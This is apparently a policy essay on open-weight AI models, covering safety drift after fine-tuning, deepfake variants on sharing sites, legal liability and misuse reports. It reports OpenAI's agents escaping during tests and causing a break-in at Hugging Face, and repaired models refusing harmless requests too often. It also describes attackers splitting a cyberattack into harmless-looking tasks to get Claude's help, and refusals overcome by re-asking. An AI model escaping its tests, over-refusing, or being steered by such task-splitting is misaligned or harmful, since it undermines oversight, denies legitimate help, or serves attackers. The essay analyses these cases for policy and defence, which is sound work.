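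*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Fine-tuning made many of them safer on some tests and less safe on others. A regulator therefore can't rely on tests of the base model, or on a single test of the variant.

Fine-tuning seems to weaken a model's safeguards more than general damage to the model would explain. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested this by changing a multilingual model's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had changed them. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as judged by a safety classifier, by 14.1 percentage points. One set of random changes raised the rate by 0.3 points and another lowered it by 0.3. In another experiment, training made a model better at summarising news but still raised the rate by 4.5 points. A community therefore can't assume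 that its model's safeguards are intact just because the model does its job well.

The base model's developer may be able to make safeguards last longer. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safeguards survive better when the developer's safety examples differ from the fine-tuning data. But a developer can't predict what data thousands of other people will use.

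Keepers of variants can also try to repair them. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, sort more than thirty methods into four groups:

| Repair | How it works | What the keeper needs |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Adjusts the finished weights by arithmetic | Reference versions of the model, including one with good safeguards |
| Retraining with constraints | Repeats the fine-tuning while protecting the safeguards | The original fine-tuning data and hours of computing |
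| Unlearning | Trains the model away from harmful content | Examples of what it should forget and what it should keep |
| Steering | Adjusts the internal numbers while the model runs | Control of the software that runs the model |

The association could use any of these. The hobbyist who compressed its model probably couldn't repeat the training, because the association would have kept the applications private. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the protection doesn't apply when someone downloads the file and runs it with other software.

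No method is reliable enough to replace testing. Seth and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether safeguards and abilities are separate enough in the weights for a patch to restore safeguards without harming abilities. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a patch on 14 models from two small families but does not claim to restore safeguards perfectly. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) tries to prevent the damage by choosing fine-tuning examples with fewer side effects.

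A repair can also make a model refuse too often, which may raise its score on a safety test but make it worse at its job. The association wouldn't want its model to refuse to read an application because the applicant mentions domestic violence, so it needs to test the repaired model on harmless requests that sound alarming as well as on harmful ones.

### Many models with similar mistakes

If every city used the same closed model, a correction would reach all of them at once, but so would any unnoticed mistake. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o too flattering reached ChatGPT users everywhere before the company withdrew it. Having many variants would not necessarily protect against this.

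Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 why uniformity can be harmful. Decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Take an invented case in which two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding:

1. Each firm's recruiters rank the outstanding applicant first 55% of the time, second 25% of the time and last 20% of the time. The two teams make their mistakes independently.
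2. The firm that chooses first therefore misses the outstanding applicant 45% of the time. The other firm's recruiters then have a 67.5% chance of hiring them. They rank the applicant first 55% of the time, and in half of the 25% of cases where they rank the applicant second, their own favourite has just taken the other job.
3. The chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding applicant is 55% + (45% × 67.5%), or about 85%.
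4. Hiring software does better than either team, ranking the outstanding applicant first 65% of the time, second 18% and last 17%. If both firms use it, they hire its top two choices, so the chance is 83%.

If a coin toss decides who chooses first, each firm improves its own chances by switching to the software, whatever the other firm does. But after both have switched, they are more likely to miss the best applicant, because neither firm can catch the software's mistakes.

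*Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, measured how far different systems fail the same people. Suppose the models in two cities each wrongly flag 100 of the same 1,000 honest applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, about ten people would be flagged by both. If the real number is 60, the overlap is six times what was expected, and moving to the other city wouldn't help those 60 people. Bommasani and colleagues used a ratio of this kind. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same base model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

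Having many variants of a model doesn't guarantee different behaviour. The "uncensored" copies that Ko tested kept almost all of their base models' bias about Taiwan. If most new fine-tuned models start from Qwen, a flaw in Qwen could reappear in thousands of models with different names. But variants can also differ a great deal. The smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 censored less than 1% of the questions that R1 censored.

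Choosing different base models doesn't entirely solve the problem either. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share mistakes, but so did the most accurate models from different companies.

Two cities that want to know whether their models provide independent judgements could run the same past applications through both and count the shared mistakes. Open weights make this easier, since each city can run the other's model if its owner publishes it. Knowing how the models are related is a poor substitute for this test. Laufer and colleagues found that models with the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble that parent, but they compared descriptions of the models, not the models' answers.

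### Hosting platforms as overseers

Sites like Hugging Face are the closest thing these variants have to a central point. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called Hugging Face, which then hosted about 300,000 models, a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. By October 2025, Xu and colleagues counted more than 2.1 million models, far too many for its staff to test by hand.

Platforms that host models can help by showing which models descend from which. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that these sites can show who develops open models and when new fine-tuned versions appear. This is useful because, according to CSET, people often test fine-tuned versions less rigorously than their bases. But these records of descent depend largely on what uploaders write. Tse and colleagues describe ways to infer a variant's base from its weights, or to mark the weights so that copies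 can be recognised, though a determined person can defeat both.

Better records could also help fixes spread. GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, already warns project owners when a component they use has a known security flaw. It can do this because projects usually list their components in a machine-readable form. Hugging Face could send similar warnings to the maintainers of every variant built on a flawed base model, if it had a record of each variant's base.

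Xu and colleagues looked for evidence that such records make a difference on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software. Restrictive licence terms there weakened over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off instead of disappearing. They also simulated new rules for Hugging Face, where the share of models whose terms outsiders can work out currently falls below 20% at the seventh generation. Letting variants inherit their parents' terms automatically made no difference unless the rule covered more than half of the unlabelled models, because many families have no terms to inherit. Requiring maintainers to declare terms worked better. When that rule covered three-quarters of the unlabelled models, the share stayed above 20% until about the twentieth generation on average, though the result varied widely between runs.

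Even with licence labels, a city would still not know whether a variant misreads dates. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which analysed 500 model cards, recommends combining cards with licences and acceptable-use policies. A useful card for a variant would also list the tests its maintainer repeated after changing the model.

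Platforms can also remove models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied variants of image generators made to depict real people. On the sharing site Civitai, they found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of two popular model families, 96% of the variants depicting real people were of women. Many seemed intended for sexual images, and the researchers found no sign that the women had consented.

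The sites' rules seem to have made some difference. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai mainly restricted the images on its own pages, so a variant could stay up if its sample images weren't explicit. In the closer study, Hawkins and colleagues classed 197 of 5,158 variants on Hugging Face (4%) and 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai (18%) as deepfake models. They selected the variants somewhat differently on each site, so the comparison is rough. Civitai also banned photorealistic models of children, and the researchers found none there, which suggests that a platform can enforce a rule it takes seriously.

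In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. A woman who wants such a model taken down may therefore have to search several sites.

Strong platforms would also become gatekeepers. Hugging Face is a private company whose investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. If it became responsible for approving variants, it could delay or remove a community's model by mistake, and the community would need a way to appeal. Warnings and better records carry less of this risk than removal because they let people decide for themselves whether to use a model.

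### National versions and shared tests

Governments are adding their own variants, such as Singapore's SEA-LION and Bulgaria's BgGPT, but have no common rules for testing them. Özcan and colleagues note that developers also lack common rules for publishing the weights of advanced models.

There is little direct evidence on whether having many variants of a model makes shared testing harder. National projects often start from the same few bases, so a fault that Singapore finds in Gemma is a useful warning to Bulgaria. But Bulgaria can't treat Singapore's good results as proof that its own version is safe, because each country's training may have changed the safeguards differently. A test translated from English may also miss local problems, such as insults or scams that exist only in one language.

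Countries can still share much of the work. In 2025 a network of government AI safety institutes jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages. They found that both the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judges that scored the answers varied between languages. Institutes could test every national version with a common set of questions plus some local ones, and have native speakers check a sample of the scores. Other countries could repeat those tests on any version whose weights are public.

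## Who answers in law for an open-weight model and its variants

Several parties may have handled a model that harms someone. Alibaba might publish a Qwen model, the tenants' association might fine-tune it, Hugging Face might host the result and a city might install it. If the model then wrongly flags an applicant for fraud, the law has to determine which of them must remedy the harm. Fewer parties could be responsible for a closed model, because the developer usually also runs it and hosts any variants.

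### What each party controls

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Publishing the weights spreads those choices among more parties:

| Party | What it controls with a closed model | What it controls with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing, filters, updates, who may use the model, when to withdraw it | Training, testing, documentation and the decision to publish |
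| Modifier | The examples it uploads; the developer can refuse them or delete the variant | Any change to the weights, including removing safeguards, and whether to publish the variant |
| Host | Accounts, logs and filters; the host is usually the developer or a cloud partner | A sharing site controls what it lists, labels and removes; a company that runs the model for others controls their accounts and filters |
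| Deployer, such as the city | Instructions, data, human review and appeals | The same, plus the choice of version and, on its own machines, the filters and logs |
| User | Requests | Requests |

Someone who runs a variant at home is its host, deployer and user, and nobody else can see what they do with it.

None of this matters much for the benefit applicant. The city made the decision, so she knows whom to sue, and a court can overturn the refusal whichever kind of model the city used. She might still struggle to get the base model corrected.

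### Where a harmed person finds nobody

A responsible party is much harder to find when the person who misused the model is anonymous. Suppose a woman discovers fake nude pictures of herself online, made on a home computer with a variant of an open-weight image generator. The person who made them is the obvious defendant, but she doesn't know who that is. The variant's maker used a pseudonym, and the site that hosted the variant has since taken it down. The developer of the base model can reply that it published a general image generator and that other people made the variant and the pictures. If the culprit had used a closed service, the company would at least have had an account name and a record of the request.

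Nobel and colleagues explain why she might get little from the developer under American law. The developer can argue that later changes to the model caused the harm, and that it couldn't have included safeguards that nobody could remove. Courts also generally refuse damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases, which would rule out many other victims' claims. Open source licences supply the files "as is", with no warranty, but this is probably the weakest of these defences against her, since she never agreed to the licence.

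Nobel and colleagues point out that, perversely, a developer that publishes dangerous weights and gives up all control may face less legal risk than one that publishes its safety tests and logs, because a plaintiff can use those documents to show what the developer knew.

### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, which is whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the weights for download counts as placing it on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models. Open-source models get a partial exemption:

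| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
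| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must let people use, change and pass on the model, and the developer can't charge for it. The Commission's guidelines treat limits based on the number of users as incompatible with a free licence, so Meta's special terms for companies with more than 700 million users would probably disqualify Llama 4.

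The exemption is based on the assumption that openness already gives companies that build on a model what they need. But the weights don't reveal the training data, and the public summary only outlines it.

A model loses the exemption if it has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

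Some of the extra duties fit open-weight models badly. The provider must report serious incidents but may never hear about one involving a copy on someone else's machine. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises this difficulty. The code encourages developers of open-weight models to build in safeguards before release, document the model well and warn the people who will build on it.

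### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a model could also become its provider. The Commission's guidelines set a high bar for this: the modification has to use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. For a model with eight billion parameters, the calculation looks like this:

1. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 7.2 × 10²³.
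2. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.
3. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 100 million operations, or 4.8 × 10¹⁸. This is 50,000 times below the threshold.
4. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train on five trillion tokens.

The tenants' association, training on 5,000 applications in three passes, would reach less than 1/300,000 of the threshold. Even AI Singapore's extra training for the Llama version of SEA-LION, on 200 billion tokens, reached about a twenty-fifth of it.

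Developers often don't say how much computing they used to train a model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the modifier then compares its own training with a fixed figure. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the lower figure corresponds to training on about 700 billion tokens, far more than a community group would use.

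A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the new training data. The Commission wants people to be able to build on existing models without taking on a large company's paperwork, and a tenants' association couldn't comply with the full rules.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals takes hardly any, and merging two models takes even less. A series of small changes can also leave no one responsible for their combined effect. If ten people in turn each added training that used 10% of the original model's computing power, they would together double the total, but none would become a provider if the Commission counted each change separately. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

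Under a different rule, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system, with duties that include risk management and technical documentation. A city that builds a benefit-sorting system from downloaded weights would probably become a provider in this way once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the delay to that date in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for leaving people without important safeguards for longer.

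The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A city that downloaded Qwen has never dealt with Alibaba, and Alibaba has no obvious reason to sign such an agreement. The developer of a closed model already has a contract with the city, although that contract may rule out high-risk uses.

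### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its market access, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

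The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on someone else's model. A start-up can report a model provider that gives it no usable documentation.

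The office is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the office's evaluation unit at 36. The office can order a model's withdrawal, but that does little about weights people have already downloaded.

The summer's amendments also made closed systems easier to supervise by giving the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI built into very large online platforms. When a city or company builds a system on another developer's weights, national authorities are usually responsible. Gao Ya (2026) reports in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that by March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

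Which authority is responsible depends on who made the system, so a national authority is also responsible for a company that builds on a closed model through an API. But anyone who uses another developer's open weights necessarily comes under a national authority, unless their system is part of a very large platform.

### Product liability in Europe

Fines go to public funds, so a harmed person has to bring a claim to get compensation. A new EU Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

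The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely and the technology is too complex for the victim to reasonably prove it. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer.

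Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Suppose volunteers publish a free medical model and a company sells a symptom checker built on it. If a patient ignores a heart attack on the checker's advice, the patient can claim from the company, even though the fault came from the volunteers' model. If a charity gives the same checker away outside any commercial activity, the patient may have no claim under the directive.

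A large company that publishes weights for free because it expects people to rent its cloud services is a harder case, and courts will have to decide whether this is a commercial activity. They may also have to decide whether a file of weights is a product, since the directive's preamble excludes mere source code and other information.

These rules don't help the benefit applicant, because they cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Lost income or discrimination alone is not enough for a claim. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

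### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Releasing weights counts as deploying a model, so open-weight models are not exempt. Covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

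Perhaps few open-weight models were trained with enough computing to fall under California's law. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half the required amount. Kimi K3.1 Pro processes each token with about 104 billion parameters. An estimate based on that figure suggests that its developer, Moonshot, would have passed the EU's threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, but would need about 160 trillion to pass California's.

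People who modify a covered model don't take on its developer's duties unless they use that much computing themselves. The law also deals mostly with disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, so the law gives the woman in the fake pictures no claim against anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Under both laws, the public would learn more about what a developer knew before it published a model, but neither law gives developers a way to learn about incidents involving copies they can't monitor.

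### China's rules for services

China's main AI rules regulate services. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in China. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures cover both open and closed models. The service's operator is responsible for what the model writes. If the model produces illegal content, the operator must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an official filing.

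This leaves less doubt about who is legally responsible. A company that runs a chatbot on downloaded weights has the same duties as one that trained its own model. Under official technical guidance from 2024, services built on someone else's model should use only models that have been through the filing process. But the measures don't cover someone who develops or runs a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do little about misuse at home or abroad. They also cover content the government wants to suppress, which helps explain why R1 avoids questions about Tiananmen Square.

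In 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China held a host responsible for a variant. The host ran a platform where users could train and share small adapters for an image generator, and some of the adapters reproduced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found that the platform had contributed to copyright infringement and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, or about $4,000. The character's licensee didn't need to find the users or sue the base model's developer. A copyright owner has an easier task than the woman in the fake pictures, though, because any host can recognise Ultraman.

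### When there was a company to pursue

Having a defendant is useful only if legal action against it has some effect. The clearest recent test is Grok, the closed model that xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X let users edit pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress women and girls in the pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

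Authorities reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the UK's media regulator opened an investigation, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop. The European Commission ordered X to keep its records. EU investigations followed under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and data protection law, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

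X first limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access.

The fix was incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the change, often telling it that the people in the photographs had not consented. The public account on X had become more restrained, but the chatbot still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests. Victims also had to pursue compensation largely on their own. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI over images of her. xAI sued her in turn, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas.

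So a single company could reduce the harm for everyone within weeks, which no developer could have done for an open-weight image generator. But some of the pressure worked because the pictures also spread on X, and regulators can put that pressure on a platform whichever model made the pictures. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, but it doesn't require anyone to remove the model.

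The scandal also led the EU to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The ban's reach over open models depends on its wording. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system for such images, or if people can foreseeably make them "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch asked in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) for protection for open-source providers who take proper precautions but whose systems others then misuse. The final text partly provides this protection, and under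 its preamble, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system.

Retraining an image generator on pornography would probably count as a significant modification. Loading a ready-made adapter takes a few clicks, and it's legally unclear whether that counts too. The person who publishes an adapter for undressing people in images is a better target for enforcement, but may be anonymous. The ban also covers only AI systems, and under the AI Act a model isn't a system until someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. These gaps could matter a great deal, because sharing sites host thousands of image-model variants made to depict real people.

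California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit is too recent to have produced a remedy. It is also limited evidence that closed models make developers easier to hold liable, because OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests, and a developer that planned to publish its weights would be just as easy to sue for an accident in its own laboratory. Closed weights make a difference after release, when a customer causes the harm and the developer still has the records.

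Private lawsuits have sometimes worked. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. That autumn the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle. If her son had talked to a downloaded model on his own computer, she would have had to sue whoever made the software or the weights, and no company could have changed the model for other children.

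### Making responsibility follow control

Buytaert would give each party duties that match its role in developing, distributing or using a model. Developers would be responsible for testing the model and deciding to release it. Sites that share models would be responsible for showing where a model came from and checking that its files are intact. Companies that build products with the model would be responsible for what it is allowed to do, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety. Governments set standards for cars and require drivers to take tests, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

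He would block a release only if a government had clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

Buytaert says he is firmly in the open-weights camp, but under his principle a developer that gives up control by publishing would still have to answer for the decision to publish. This addresses the perverse incentive that Nobel and colleagues describe.

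His plan is less helpful when the person at fault can't be found or can't pay. The comparison with cars leaves out number plates and compulsory insurance, which exist to deal with this problem. Many countries also have a fund for the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI could compensate the woman in the fake pictures without making her prove who made them, but somebody would have to decide which developers and hosts pay into it.

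Nobel and colleagues suggest several places where courts or legislators could add liability. A host could be liable for misuse it could have foreseen and prevented. An organisation that uses a model could have a duty to read its documentation and known flaws first, with more care expected for riskier uses. A city could meet that duty more easily than a volunteer. They also warn that small projects can't afford lawsuits, so a crude liability rule might leave only large companies willing to publish anything. In the United States, courts might treat weights as protected speech, although legal scholars disagree about this.

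### Licences, safe harbours and disclosure

Developers can easily forbid harmful uses in their licences, but these bans can be weak. Özcan and colleagues cite the example of Chinese military researchers who allegedly used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Most such terms are also no longer visible after a few generations of variants. Even when the terms survive, normally only the developer can enforce them, so a victim depends on a company that may have no reason to sue.

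The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading American laboratories the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate on security and on preventing the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give communities a steadier supply of models, and the evaluations might provide evidence of what a developer knew before release. But the protection would cover only antitrust claims, so it wouldn't settle who is liable when a variant harms someone.

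Nobel and colleagues want a safe harbour from liability for the kinds of openness that help outsiders audit a model, so that a developer could publish its safety tests without giving plaintiffs grounds to sue. The woman in the fake pictures might lose some evidence, but regulators and researchers would probably see more of it before anyone was harmed.

The Trump administration has discussed making American companies disclose on their websites when they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The main aim is to discourage companies from using these models, and in November it was unclear whether the idea would become a rule. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Qwen, a Chinese model. The company told Reuters that it mostly uses American models and runs the Chinese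 ones through approved American hosts.

Disclosure would help with accountability if it covered every model. Customers can't connect a bad answer with a known flaw in Qwen unless they know that the company uses Qwen. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A disclosure rule for Chinese models alone would reveal those links, but the benefit applicant would learn nothing from it if her city used Llama or GPT. It would help her more if public bodies had to name the model, its version and whoever modified it.

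## How much safety central control provides, and what is lost without it

A company that hosts a model for others can act as soon as it notices misuse, without waiting for a court to decide who is liable. It gives up this power if it publishes the weights. How much safety this sacrifices depends on how well hosts use the power and how soon attackers could download an equally capable model from someone else.

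### What a host can do

Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can shut down the accounts behind them. In systems like this, a small separate model usually reads each request or answer and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. The host can then block the answer, pass the case to its staff or review the user's other requests.

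Reviewing past use matters because misuse is rare. Suppose 10 million people use a service and 1,000 of them are attackers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the host closed every flagged account, only about one in twelve would belong to an attacker.

A host can also correct its safeguards after launch. For example, Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which are prompts that get the model past its safeguards. When a jailbreak works, the company can change its filters for every customer without retraining the model. The developer of an open-weight model has no such filters to change.

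Tse and colleagues note that developers also lose control over labelling. A host can put hidden marks in text or images so that others can recognise them as AI-made, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave the marks out. The developer also can't trace a fake video or a cyberattack back to the person who used its model.

Published weights retain the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can remove it and may not need to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task. The testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times.

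### What developers' misuse reports show

The best evidence that hosts catch attackers comes from the hosts' own reports. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. The company banned the accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024.

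In November 2025 Anthropic described a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, closing accounts and warning the targets. By then the group had broken into a few of them.

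In September, Anthropic (2026) published more cases, covering December 2025 to August 2026, and tried to measure how much AI increased an attack's speed, scale and depth. It found the danger greater across the whole course of an attack than in the much-discussed step of writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. In a separate analysis of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

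These reports prove that a host can detect some attackers and cut them off, but they don't show what share of attackers the host catches, because nobody knows how many it missed. The 832 accounts were also selected from a larger number of bans, limited to those with enough detail to study. Outsiders can't check the selection, and a company that sells supervised access has a reason to publicise its successes.

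The misuse reports also don't cover what banned users did next. Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams will monitor and block them (Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*). If he is right, the most careful attackers never appear in misuse reports. The Chinese group is a counterexample, but it chose Claude in 2025, when open-weight models were weaker, and bans achieve less as those models improve.

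### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge such alternatives. They argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, and that anyone who claims that open models are dangerous should answer six questions. For a gang that might use a model to break into a hospital, they would be:

1. Who is the attacker, and what exactly would they do with the model?
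2. How often do such attacks succeed already, without open models?
3. What defences do hospitals already have?
4. What evidence is there that an open model makes attacks more frequent or more harmful?
5. How easily could hospitals defend themselves against the new attacks?
6. Which assumptions does the answer depend on?

Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse hadn't answered enough of these questions to establish a marginal risk. They saw little evidence of marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, and much stronger evidence of it from fake sexual images. The questions are still good ones, but the judgement about software is out of date, since models now find flaws and build working exploits.

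How much safety central control provides can depend on the attacker. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that Anthropic's Mythos would be much more dangerous than Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 in the hands of an amateur, but would add much less to the capabilities of a hostile state with hundreds of hacking experts.

They also depend on time. If another developer would soon publish an equally capable model, a release mainly brings the danger forward:

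added attacks ≈ months brought forward × extra attacks per month

If a model enables 20 extra attacks a month and a similar one would have appeared three months later, publishing it adds about 60 attacks. This reasoning is weaker if developers copy one another's decisions, because an early release may then encourage the next one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka's December 2026 estimate of a three-month lag is for general ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The US testers at CAISI, however, found a smaller lag in hacking than in general ability when they tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model published in June 2026. They judged its hacking skill about equal to that of a closed model from February 2026 and its general ability about equal to that of one from December 2025.

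| Estimate | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026, for GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026, for GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, for GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, for GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
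| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate.

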